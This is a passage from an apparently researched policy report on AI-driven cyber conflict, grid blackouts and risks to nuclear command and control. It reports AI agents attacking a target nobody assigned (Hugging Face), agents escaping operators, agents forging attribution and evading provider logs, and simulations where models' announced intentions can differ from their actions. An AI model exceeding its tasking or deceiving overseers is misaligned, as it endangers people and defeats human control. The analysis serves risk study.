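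These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues included in their review, 157 dealt with AI's abilities in attack and defence and only 23 with the spread of failures between systems. They call this evidence sparse and say that such cascades are hard to observe. Their main example, an AI assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action to a grid operator, is hypothetical. They cite Dubber and Lazar for the claim that AI could spread failures faster than people can respond, but Dubber and Lazar reported no observed cascade, so the review adds little independent support for that claim.

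The paper by Thapa and colleagues is more useful on what remains unknown. Most research testbeds cover a single system with clear boundaries, so an agent's success on one simulated plant doesn't show whether the failure would spread to a neighbouring town. Thapa and colleagues want tests that include old equipment, operators' procedures and the paths by which failures can spread, and that measure how long defenders take to contain a failure as well as whether the attack works. They leave open how to limit what an AI system may do while it is running, how to trace which utilities share a model or supplier, and who has the authority to quarantine a shared model that many companies depend on.

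The last question matters most in the first hours of a common-mode failure. Ten utilities could each make a sensible decision to switch off a suspect AI system, and all ten would then be without the tool they had planned to use for recovery.

### What a large cyber-caused blackout could cost

The best-known estimate comes from *Business Blackout*, a 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, malware infects the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States and makes 50 generators overload and burn out. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington, DC, and leaves 93 million people without power. Some areas regain power within 24 hours, while others wait weeks.

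The study estimated the loss to the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in its most extreme version, which assumed more damage and a slower recovery. The lower figure is at least 24 times the estimated US cost of the 2003 blackout, though fewer than twice as many people lose power in the study's scenario. Most of the difference comes from the destroyed generators, the weeks without electricity, and the longer-term economic effects that the study included.

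The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether attackers could destroy dozens of generators at about the same time. The Aurora test wrecked only one, under much easier conditions. The study presents the scenario as improbable but technologically possible. An attack that tripped the same 50 generators without breaking them might cause losses in the billions of dollars, as the 2003 blackout did. Losses could be higher if the attackers kept interrupting the recovery.

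### Why most cascades stop

Grids have protection against collapse, and in both of the blackouts above it kept the power on for most people on the wider grid. In 2003, long lines on the edge of the failing region tripped quickly and separated it from the rest of the eastern grid, which was not seriously affected. In 2025, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance after the lines to France disconnected. Relays also took power stations offline before the surges could wreck them, so the stations were in good condition for the restart. Such shutdowns can contribute to a blackout that lasts a day, but they often prevent one that would last for months.

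Separating an area from the rest of the grid saves it only if it can generate enough power for itself. Cleveland became an electrical island in 2003 and automatically cut off about 1,300 MW of demand, but its remaining power stations still tripped. Spare capacity also has to be in the right place. Harrow Valley had 625 MW of capacity left, but it didn't help once one line was carrying more than its share of the power. Crews can work around a compromised control system by operating equipment manually, as long as they are available and can contact one another.

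All three protections work best against a single failure. An attack on many sites could use up the spare capacity, leave islands short of power and spread the crews too thinly. It could also target the protective devices, although these are among the harder things to attack.

No publicly known cyberattack has blacked out an entire country, and the blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine lasted for hours. This is evidence that a national collapse is hard to cause, because Russia had skilled hackers, a strong motive and several years to try. It is weaker evidence about conflicts between other states, most of which have had good reasons not to attempt such an attack. Almost all of the evidence also dates from a period when attacking more targets required more skilled people.

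A large, successful attack on a power grid would most likely black out a region for a day or two. To cut power for weeks, attackers would probably have to destroy equipment at many sites or keep getting back in, and nobody has yet shown that agents can do either against defended utilities.

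## How a cyber conflict could touch nuclear command and control

A cyber conflict could involve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) even if it caused no blackouts. An intruder would only have to reach a system that a government uses to detect a missile attack or send orders, or make the government believe the system had been reached. No cyberattack is publicly known to have disrupted a country's nuclear command. The evidence that one could is mostly arguments about how these systems fit together, plus a few flaws that officials found and a 2010 equipment failure that cut contact with 50 American missiles.

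### Satellites with two jobs

The entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems gives an enemy in a conventional war a reason to attack parts of the nuclear system. The usual example is American early-warning satellites, which warn of a nuclear attack on the United States but also detect conventional missiles fired at targets in Europe, giving missile-defence crews there time to prepare. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that Russia might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through, and that the attack would look to Americans like preparation for nuclear war.

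Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, names three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear escalation that the attacker did not intend:

- **Crisis instability:** a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons and feels pressure to use them first.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** a state mistakes an attack that supports a conventional campaign for preparation for a nuclear one.
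- **The damage-limitation window:** a state plans to limit the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war, mainly by destroying enemy weapons before launch. If it thinks it will soon lose the sensors and communications it needs for this, it may act while it still can.

The damage-limitation window applies mainly to the United States. Acton later added a preface to make clear that he does not think the United States could disarm China or Russia. But the United States openly plans for damage-limitation operations, and its leaders might be reluctant to give up that option in a large war, partly because they might not realise how badly it would work.

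Attacks of this kind have probably become more likely. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls them "incidental attacks" and gives four reasons for the increase. Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles can now threaten more command equipment. The United States relies more on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional missions. Cost-cutting since the Cold War has left its nuclear command with fewer backups. And China, Russia and the United States all plan to attack an enemy's command systems in a conventional war.

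New weapons could also draw systems that now serve only a nuclear purpose into a conventional conflict. If the United States deployed long-range conventional gliders, Russia would probably detect their launch best with its warning satellites, which would give the United States a new reason to attack those satellites.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* disputes the argument. It suggests that entanglement might deter attacks, because leaders may decide that hitting a system that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons is too risky. It also notes that states have struck such systems without starting a nuclear war. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow.

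The deterrence argument also holds only if the attacker knows what it is attacking. A commander who targets a radar with a missile usually knows this, but an agent moving between servers in a military network may not, and the people who launched it may not either.

### How an intrusion could cause a false alarm

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes three mistakes that could convince a state that somebody was attacking its nuclear deterrent.

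In a cyber conflict, a country could mistake spying for an attack. Suppose its analysts find a hidden program in the network that tracks its mobile missile launchers. They would know that some of their defences had failed, but they would need time to work out whether the program only copies data or can also disable the network. Even if it only copies data, an enemy could use the launchers' locations to destroy them, and the flaw that let the program in could also let in a more harmful one.

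An attack could also spread further than its operators intended, as NotPetya did. Malware aimed at a conventional force might reach a nuclear network, even one that engineers had tried to isolate. According to Acton, every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. The command systems for these aircraft and missiles are one place where nuclear and conventional networks can connect.

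Finally, a state could blame the wrong attacker. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that somebody had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The same mistake would be easier to make now that criminals and state-aligned groups share attack frameworks such as ARTEX.

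A false alarm can occur without any intrusion. A sophisticated cyberattack might leave no visible trace, so a government that believes its adversary is highly skilled can suspect an attack whenever old equipment fails. Acton adds that operators may be tempted to blame a cyberattack to avoid taking responsibility for the failure.

### Schneider's theory of network structure

Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies technology and security at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that the danger depends on the shape of the network as well as on entanglement. In a centralised network, most information passes through a few large hubs, with few alternative paths. This makes it efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can cripple it. A dispersed network, such as the internet, has many small nodes and many paths between them. It can lose a lot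 of nodes and still work, but it is harder to control and expensive to build securely.

Combining the two shapes with entanglement gives four cases, and Schneider expects a different danger in each:

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional systems entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Nuclear and conventional systems separate** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

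Deliberate nuclear use depends on the attacker's confidence. If a state's nuclear network is separate from its other networks and runs through one hub, an enemy knows exactly what it is attacking and can expect to do severe damage. It might then strike first, hoping that the other side couldn't retaliate.

Suppose all of a country's warning data passes through one centre, and an enemy has a 60 percent chance of disabling it. If there are instead five centres, any of which could do the whole job, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of disabling all five is about 8 percent (0.6⁵). Few governments would risk a nuclear war on those odds. But if all five centres run the same software, a single flaw could bring the chance back up towards 60 percent, so the country may have much less protection than it thinks, even if the centres are far apart.

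An enemy has good conventional reasons to attack an entangled hub and may not realise that it also supports nuclear operations. In a dispersed, entangled network, no single node is as tempting a target, but the network is so complicated that its own operators may not foresee how a fault or an attack will affect it. Schneider thinks this complexity makes accidents more likely.

Schneider's table shows which danger she expects to be greatest in each case, but not how likely nuclear use is. It is untested, since no cyberattack has led to nuclear use. It is mainly useful for showing that separating nuclear systems from conventional ones doesn't remove all the danger. Between 2017 and 2019, the US Air Force made decisions that would partly separate its nuclear satellites from its conventional ones, mostly as a by-product of changes in how it buys equipment. By Schneider's reasoning, this should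 make inadvertent nuclear use less likely. But if the separate nuclear network had only a few satellites and ground stations, it would become a clearer target for an enemy planning a first strike.

### Sensors, weapons and command posts

Schneider then applies the theory to the parts of a nuclear force. Warning once depended on a few satellites that were rarely used for conventional operations. The United States now combines data from many sensors, so the loss of one matters much less, and software can compare their reports and discard obvious errors. The weak points are now the data-processing centres, which are few, valuable and used for both nuclear and conventional operations.

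She considers three ways of attacking such a centre:

- **Making the building unusable**, for example by cutting its electricity or cooling. This probably wouldn't last, because most centres should have backups. It would mainly help an enemy that was ready to strike within that short time.
- **Interfering with the cables and radio links** that carry data in and out. Many of these attacks require physical access or a position near the transmitter.
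- **Altering the data** while the centre continues to work.

Schneider thinks attacks on trust in data are the most dangerous. Staff know what they have lost when a centre goes silent, but they may not know for weeks that somebody has changed its data. Once they find one false report, they have to doubt the rest. Suppose analysts learn that 2 of their 20 sensors have sent false readings for a month. The other 18 are probably fine, but during an apparent attack the analysts may not have time to check them. Complicated software makes this worse because operators who don't understand how it reaches its conclusions can't easily tell when to believe it.

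Stuxnet has already deceived operators of industrial equipment by showing them normal readings while it broke their centrifuges. Nuclear warning systems are harder to fool because American policy calls for two independent sources, so an attacker who wanted to invent a missile attack would have to fake it convincingly in both. The two-source policy offers less protection against an attacker who only wants to create doubt, since discrediting one source would leave officials unable to confirm a warning from the other.

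Schneider associates these attacks mainly with accidental use, which seems slightly off. She defines an accident as involving no choice to use nuclear weapons, but a president who launched them because of false data would have chosen to use them, which is closer to inadvertent use.

Her argument makes more sense if the route to an accident is indirect. A government that doesn't trust its networks may put its forces on high alert, or let officers further down the chain of command decide to launch. A misunderstood order or a technical fault could then lead to an accidental launch. Acton describes a related temptation to remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, for fear that hackers could use them to block an authorised launch. These steps would strengthen the "always" half of the always/never requirement but weaken the "never" half.

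Weapons are scarcer than sensors, and the United States and Russia have fewer missiles, bombers and submarines than they did during the Cold War, so each one matters more. A hidden flaw in a component that many weapons share, such as a computer chip, would create the greatest incentive for a deliberate first strike, because an enemy that could disable most of a country's weapons might think it could strike safely. But the enemy would have to infiltrate the supply chain years in advance, and it couldn't fully test the flaw before relying on it.

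Command posts are few by design, so that a rogue officer can't order a launch. Schneider considers them the most dangerous targets but also the hardest to reach, since an attacker would probably need either physical access to cables inside the country or a way to break into encrypted radio and satellite links. AI agents can't easily get that physical access without human help.

Acton also doubts that anyone could permanently switch off an adversary's nuclear command. He thinks a cyberattack could at best be a "pause button", because states have several overlapping systems and, given enough time, could find ways to send orders without electronics. Even a pause could be frightening during a crisis, when a government might not know how long it would last.

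### Three routes to a nuclear crisis

The March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents compares three routes from a cyberattack to a nuclear crisis:

| Target | What agents could change | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian systems, such as banks and hospitals | More severe disruption | States would probably have time to calm the situation |
| Infrastructure, such as power grids and ports | More physical destruction | A state willing to do this is probably already prepared for war |
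| Military systems entangled with NC3 | More operations, with less predictable effects | The target may fear a first strike and have too little time to check |

The report treats the military route as the most dangerous because leaders may feel they have little time to respond. They can spend days finding out who shut down their country's hospitals and calling other governments, but if they find an intruder next to a missile-warning system during a crisis, they may think they have only minutes.

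The reasoning about infrastructure is less convincing. A state that deliberately destroys a power grid may well be ready for war, but an agent could also destroy equipment that its operators only meant to study. Two countries already at war are also more likely to misread whatever happens next. An attack on a grid could therefore raise the risk of a misunderstanding about NC3, even if it wouldn't cause a nuclear crisis by itself.

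According to the report, agents increase the danger from attacks on military systems for two reasons. They make these attacks cheaper, so states will carry out more of them. The attacks have also usually required long preparation for one particular effect, and agents could make them closer to ready-to-use tools.

People also understand agents' failures less well than those of ordinary malware, because an agent chooses its own steps instead of following fixed code. Its operators may be too confident that they know what it will do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had assigned them that target. Even states that doubt they can predict what agents will do may deploy them if they want an effect they can't achieve otherwise or fear falling behind in a crisis.

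An agent's judgement could also prevent some mistakes. In Monterrey, Claude recognised a gateway to the water utility's equipment without being told to look for one. A well-instructed agent might recognise a nuclear-warning server in the same way and leave it alone, which NotPetya could not have done. But if the agent recognised the server only after breaking in, defenders could still find its traces and draw the wrong conclusion.

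The risk also depends on who is using the agents. A state with good intelligence services can better identify which of its adversary's systems have nuclear roles, though it may decide to take the risk anyway. States with poorer intelligence are more likely to hit such a system by mistake. Criminals and terrorists may not know or care whether a system has a nuclear role, and if one of their agents reached NC3 during a confrontation between two states, each state might blame the other.

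### How the risk grows with the number of operations

Suppose each operation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of touching an entangled system. If the operations are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* operations does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Number of operations | Chance of at least one contact |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A risk of 1 in 1,000 looks negligible for one operation but becomes close to a certainty over thousands. The 1 in 1,000 figure is hypothetical, but thousands of operations are plausible given how widely ARTEX has already spread.

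The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one state's agents would probably share the same instructions and the same information about their targets. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state's map of an adversary's networks mislabels a warning system as an ordinary one. If the map is wrong, each operation has a 1-in-100 chance of touching the system. If it is right, the agents always avoid it. The average risk per operation is still 1 in 1,000, but the totals are very different:

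| Number of operations | Independent | Shared map |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 10% |

With a shared map, the chance of at least one contact never exceeds 10 percent, however many operations there are. But if the map is wrong, 5,000 operations would produce about 50 contacts. Defenders might take one intrusion for a mistake, but if they found dozens around their warning system, they would have good reason to suspect a coordinated attack.

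The risk per operation would also be higher in a war. In peacetime, a careful state could order its agents to avoid anything that might have a nuclear role. If this reduced the risk of contact with a nuclear system to 1 in 100,000 per operation, 5,000 independent operations would carry a total risk of about 5 percent. In a war, the same state would want to attack air defences and military communications, many of which are entangled with nuclear systems. If the risk rose to 1 in 100 per operation, 100 independent operations would carry a total risk of about 63 percent.

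Most contacts would also do no harm. Defenders might never notice them, or might notice them outside a crisis, when they had time to investigate. If only 1 contact in 100 was noticed during a crisis, the original 1-in-1,000 risk would again fall to 1 in 100,000. The calculation gives a good reason to limit operations near military networks, especially during a crisis, but it can't show that nuclear use is likely, because that also depends on whether leaders would respond with force.

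### Whether a blackout could disable nuclear command

An attack on the civilian power grid would probably not disable nuclear command, control and communications by itself. Important military sites have generators and other backup power, which Schneider expects to limit the effect of an attack on a centre's electricity. Suppose a blackout affects 40 sites with two generators each, and each generator independently has a 1 in 50 chance of failing to start. The chance that a particular site loses both is 1 in 2,500, and the chance that at least one of the 40 does is about 1.6 percent.

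That assumes the generators fail independently. They might share contaminated fuel, or use the same controller, with a flaw that an attacker could exploit in all of them. The generators would also need fuel deliveries during a blackout that lasted weeks.

Communication lines may be a weaker point than electricity. Military bases often lease lines from civilian telephone companies. During a blackout, those lines work only as long as the companies' batteries and generators do. How much of NC3 depends on them isn't publicly known. The more important links should have alternatives by radio, satellite or aircraft, so a blackout would be more likely to cut some paths than all of them. Losing some would still leave less protection against a second attack or an ordinary fault.

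Aircraft are an important part of the backup because they don't need the local grid or the ground-based control centres. Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* reports that a crew aboard a Navy E-6B Mercury sent test commands to missile sites in Montana in September 2026. The Air Force runs such tests about twice a year, without launching anything. The test sites were isolated from the rest of the force and the exercise took months to plan, so it shows that the equipment works, but not how well it would work during an attack.

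Officers could also mistake a communications blackout for an attack. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, interviewed military officers who tended to interpret a loss of communications this way. Acton cites this account but stresses that it is old. Communications now fail much less often, and the United States no longer gives officers advance authority to launch. Losing communications would be more dangerous in a state that does give officers this authority.

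### The missiles that went silent in 2010

The closest real example of a sudden loss of contact came on 23 October 2010, when a control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). These were a third of the base's missiles and a ninth of the country's land-based force. Hackers were not involved, and an Air Force spokesman said that a control centre had apparently communicated out of turn.

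Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board. *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reports that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s.

Personnel saw error messages and warnings that launch sites were down, and hurriedly inspected the silos to make sure nobody had broken in. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reports that the base's two other squadrons, with 50 missiles each, remained fully operational, and that the military grew less concerned once it knew the cause was technical. The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*.

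The incident is reassuring about redundancy, because the fault affected only one squadron and the rest of the force carried on. But it raises doubts about how quickly officials could rule out an attack. The outage lasted longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, and somebody had to visit the silos to check them. The White House received its briefing on the Tuesday, three days after the failure. Officials could take their time because there was no crisis. If the same board had failed while the United States and Russia were fighting, a cyberattack would have been a very plausible explanation.

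### Old systems and their replacements

Some military commanders and experts think intruders would struggle to get into nuclear command. Senior American commanders have told the Senate that the cyber threat to today's NC3 is "fairly minimal". The March 2026 report attributes this to the age of the equipment, which has few connections to other systems and relatively little software to attack. Three Russian experts, including a retired general from the missile forces, argued that their country's command system was isolated, well protected and probably not vulnerable to cyberattack.

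These statements warrant caution, since commanders have little to gain from publicly admitting that their nuclear forces are vulnerable. The Russian experts also conceded that the radio channels that control satellites, especially early-warning satellites, were more exposed. Another influential Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new threat to nuclear forces.

Investigators have also found serious flaws in old American systems. In the 1990s, a firewall problem could have let outsiders send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. Several weaknesses that became known in the 2010s could have let an attacker disable nuclear weapons or stop crews from monitoring them. The age and isolation of these systems did not prevent the flaws, though there is no public evidence that anyone exploited them.

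The United States now has to replace much of this equipment. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, explains that many components are analogue and that engineers are only now converting them to digital. Digital systems should be faster and easier to connect, but they bring new vulnerabilities in software, radio links and supply chains. Responsibility for the work is divided among several organisations, which makes it harder to keep the whole system secure.

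It is also hard to say where nuclear command ends. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other military networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear system. Commanders want to combine data from all of them. In Schneider's terms, this makes the country harder to blind because it has many more sensors, but it also creates large, entangled hubs, where she expects the main danger to be inadvertent nuclear use.

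Modernisation can strengthen the backups too. Coughlan reports in *US Navy Accepts Next-Generation Aircraft To Modernize Strategic Communications* that in October 2026 the US Navy accepted the first airframe for the plane that will replace the E-6B. The airframe still needs its communications equipment, so the E-6Bs will have to provide the airborne link between the president and the nuclear forces for some years.

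AI is also entering these systems. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. Less than a year later, Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was making progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear uses of AI were a low priority. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that the safety rules for such systems were not yet in place.

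If a defending agent isolated the wrong machine in a missile field, crews could lose contact with their weapons, as they did in Wyoming, and the logs would show that security software had just detected an attack.

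## Would leaders escalate? The evidence on cyberattacks, misreading and AI advice

Officials who saw those logs would have to decide whether a war had begun. Governments that suffered cyberattacks have nearly always chosen not to escalate. But none is publicly known to have faced an attack by AI agents on its nuclear command during a crisis, perhaps while taking advice from an AI system of its own.

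### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to fighting

Researchers have looked for escalation in databases of cyberattacks, conventional wars, war games and surveys. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reports that in all four, cyber operations were not associated with more violent crises and sometimes calmed them. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. When Iranian hackers disrupted Albanian government services in 2022, Albania, a NATO member, cut diplomatic relations but used no force.

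A cyberattack can replace a military one. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) argues that cyber operations have tended to give great powers a way to respond without escalating. An exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

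Public opinion seems to favour restraint too. In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked people about attacks with the same effects but different means, and found less support for retaliation after cyber operations than after physical attacks, according to *Responding to Uncertainty*. The reason is unclear, since other studies found that people have similar psychological reactions to cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism. Public opinion is also only indirect evidence about leaders, who have secret intelligence and less time.

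Researchers have offered several explanations for the restraint, and AI agents would weaken some of them:

- **Most effects are temporary.** A government whose services return within days has less to avenge. This would no longer apply if an attack destroyed transformers.
- **Cyberattacks make poor threats.** They are slow to prepare, and the victim often can't tell what the attacker wants or whether it could strike again. Agents would shorten the preparation.
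- **Both sides can keep quiet.** A government that hasn't announced an intrusion is under little pressure to respond. It could hardly hide the failure of fifty utilities in one week.
- **Rivals share networks and suppliers**, so an attacker may hurt itself. An agent that has escaped its operators might not take this into account.
- **Governments can talk.** In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear-risk communication link for cyber incidents as well, and the Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Russia about election interference.

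The attackers' caution may also explain much of this record. States have mostly avoided cyberattacks that they expected to start a war, so their victims' restraint shows little about how governments would react to something worse. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, written during the Biden administration, notes that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Schneider similarly says in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that there is plenty of data about cyber operations but very little about cyber and nuclear operations together.

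### A war game about hacking nuclear command

Because there are no real cases to study, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) simulated some in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They divided 580 people, including military officers, officials and academics, into 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising and seizes a border region. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

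The researchers varied only which side could hack the other. Some teams had an "exploit", a secret way to cut the neighbour off from its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had one to use against them. A third group was in both situations, and a fourth was in neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. All of those teams had an exploit:

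| Team's position, second scenario | Planned to hack the enemy's nuclear command | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Has an exploit, is not vulnerable | 82% | 21% |
| Has an exploit, is vulnerable | 92% | 11% |
| Has no exploit | Just over 30% | 0% |

In the game, vulnerable teams without an exploit mostly became more cautious, and some doubted that their own weapons would work. Many theorists had expected the opposite, that a state afraid of losing control of its weapons would use them early. The teams with an exploit were overconfident. They often combined the hack with air strikes or commando raids on the neighbour's nuclear forces, although their briefing said that nobody knew how long the hack would last. Almost a third of the teams without an exploit assumed they could hack the enemy anyway.

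Vulnerable teams created danger in other ways. Several wanted to automate nuclear launch or let junior commanders order it. One team authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on its nuclear command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. Under such an order, an agent that strayed into the wrong network could trigger a nuclear strike without any decision by the head of state.

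Nine percent is ten teams at most, so the differences between groups in the game depend on a handful of decisions. The teams played against a script, so they never faced an opponent's reply. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit far more powerful than a real one would probably be. Even so, the results suggest that a government that believes its agents can disable an enemy's nuclear command may be more dangerous than one that fears the same attack.

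### Who did it, and did they mean to?

The players knew who their opponent was, but a real government might not. Investigators usually identify hackers by habits such as the tools they reuse, the servers they rent, the language of their notes and the hours they work. Human hackers already forge such clues. In February 2018, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces of a North Korean group, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military officers.

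An agent could do this more thoroughly. Its operators could give it published reports on another group and tell it to copy that group's methods in every step, including the spelling mistakes. It also has no working hours to reveal a time zone. But an agent that runs on a commercial model leaves records with the model's provider, which is how Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in such detail. Attackers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

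Less certainty about who was behind an attack would probably mean less retaliation. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey in which 2,025 people chose between possible responses to an attack on the United States. In one option, intelligence services might be 70 percent sure that China was responsible, and in another, 40 percent sure that it was Britain. Support for retaliation fell as certainty decreased. But in a crisis with one obvious enemy, officials may feel more certain than the evidence justifies, as they did in 1998 when they blamed Iraq for attacks by teenage hackers.

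Even if the victim correctly identifies the government that launched an agent, it may not know whether that government intended the attack. The government may have ordered the intrusion, given careless instructions or lost control of the agent, or someone else may have hijacked it. If the government blames the software, the victim has little reason to believe this claim, because a government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same.

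OpenAI could make this claim credibly about the Hugging Face intrusion because it had records of what its agents did and let outside investigators examine them. A military might prefer not to show its agents' logs to an adversary, even if that meant not being believed, because the logs would reveal its targets, its methods and the security flaws it relied on.

### From an intrusion to a suspected first strike

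Suppose analysts find an intruder in a network that supports missile warning. Their government wants to know how likely it is that the intruder is preparing the way for a nuclear first strike. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a strike is coming than if it isn't. Suppose that before finding the intrusion, the government put the chance that its rival was preparing a strike at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. If the intrusion is ten times more likely when a strike is coming, the odds become 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9 percent. That is alarming, but the intrusion probably still has another purpose, such as spying.

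In a crisis, the government would start from a higher probability, and the same evidence would lead it to a very different conclusion:

| Probability before the discovery | After, if ten times likelier | After, if five times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (quiet year) | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% (tension) | 9% | 5% |
| 10% (serious crisis) | 53% | 36% |
| 25% (conventional war) | 77% | 63% |

The last column shows that if cheap agents make intrusions with harmless or criminal motives twice as common, finding an intrusion becomes half as strong a sign of a coming strike. A government that adjusted for this would worry less about each intrusion, but one that still assumed harmless and criminal intrusions were rare would overreact.

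Another easy mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If the estimated chance of a strike is 1 percent, two independent intrusions, each ten times more likely before a strike than otherwise, would raise it to about 50 percent. But if both intrusions came from copies of one agent with the same instructions, the second would add little, and the estimate should stay close to the 9 percent justified by the first alone. A campaign by AI agents could produce dozens of such intrusions in one night.

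All these figures are invented, and no government has measured the real ones. A 53 percent chance of attack also does not make it sensible to strike first, because a state whose submarines can retaliate can usually risk waiting.

### Minutes to decide

Investigating an intrusion takes days, but a missile warning leaves only minutes to respond. The best-known test of human judgement under that pressure came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when early-warning satellites reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more.

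Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. But he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He could not have launched anything himself. His report would have gone up a chain of command whose members had even less time.

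An intrusion could make a later false alarm like this one more convincing. If a warning were twenty times more likely during an attack than at other times, a government that had put the chance of attack at 1 percent would raise its estimate to 17 percent after a warning. A government that already put the chance at 53 percent because of an intruder in its networks would raise its estimate to 96 percent.

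That last step is mistaken, however, because an intruder in the warning network might have caused the alarm, so the alarm deserves less trust than usual. A calm official would probably notice this, but one with ten minutes left might see the intrusion and the alarm as two signs of attack that confirm each other.

### AI in warning and advice

AI could help at this point by comparing more sensor data than a duty officer can read. It could also do harm by giving a wrong answer too convincingly. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. Most nuclear states have made similar statements.

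AI advice could influence nuclear decisions even if no AI system were part of nuclear command. These decisions draw on intelligence summaries, estimates of an enemy's intentions and lists of military options, and staff can use a language model to help prepare each one. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

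Supporters think AI advice could improve judgement. Leo Keay argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that nuclear strategy has always rested on a few historical crises and small war games, and that AI could explore far more paths a crisis might take. Leaders could then see in advance where escalation tends to get out of control. This is a good argument for using AI in planning, when people have months to check its suggestions, but a weaker one for relying on its advice during an emergency.

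The main worry about emergencies is that people will defer to machines. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft after their system wrongly identified both as missiles. Petrov doubted his computers partly because he knew how new they were. He might have found it harder to doubt a system that had been right for ten years and explained its conclusion in fluent Russian. Designers also have to train warning systems on simulated attacks and ordinary missile launches, because there have been no real nuclear attacks for such systems to detect.

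### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models would act as leaders. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as the heads of two fictional nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A side won outright by gaining enough territory. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

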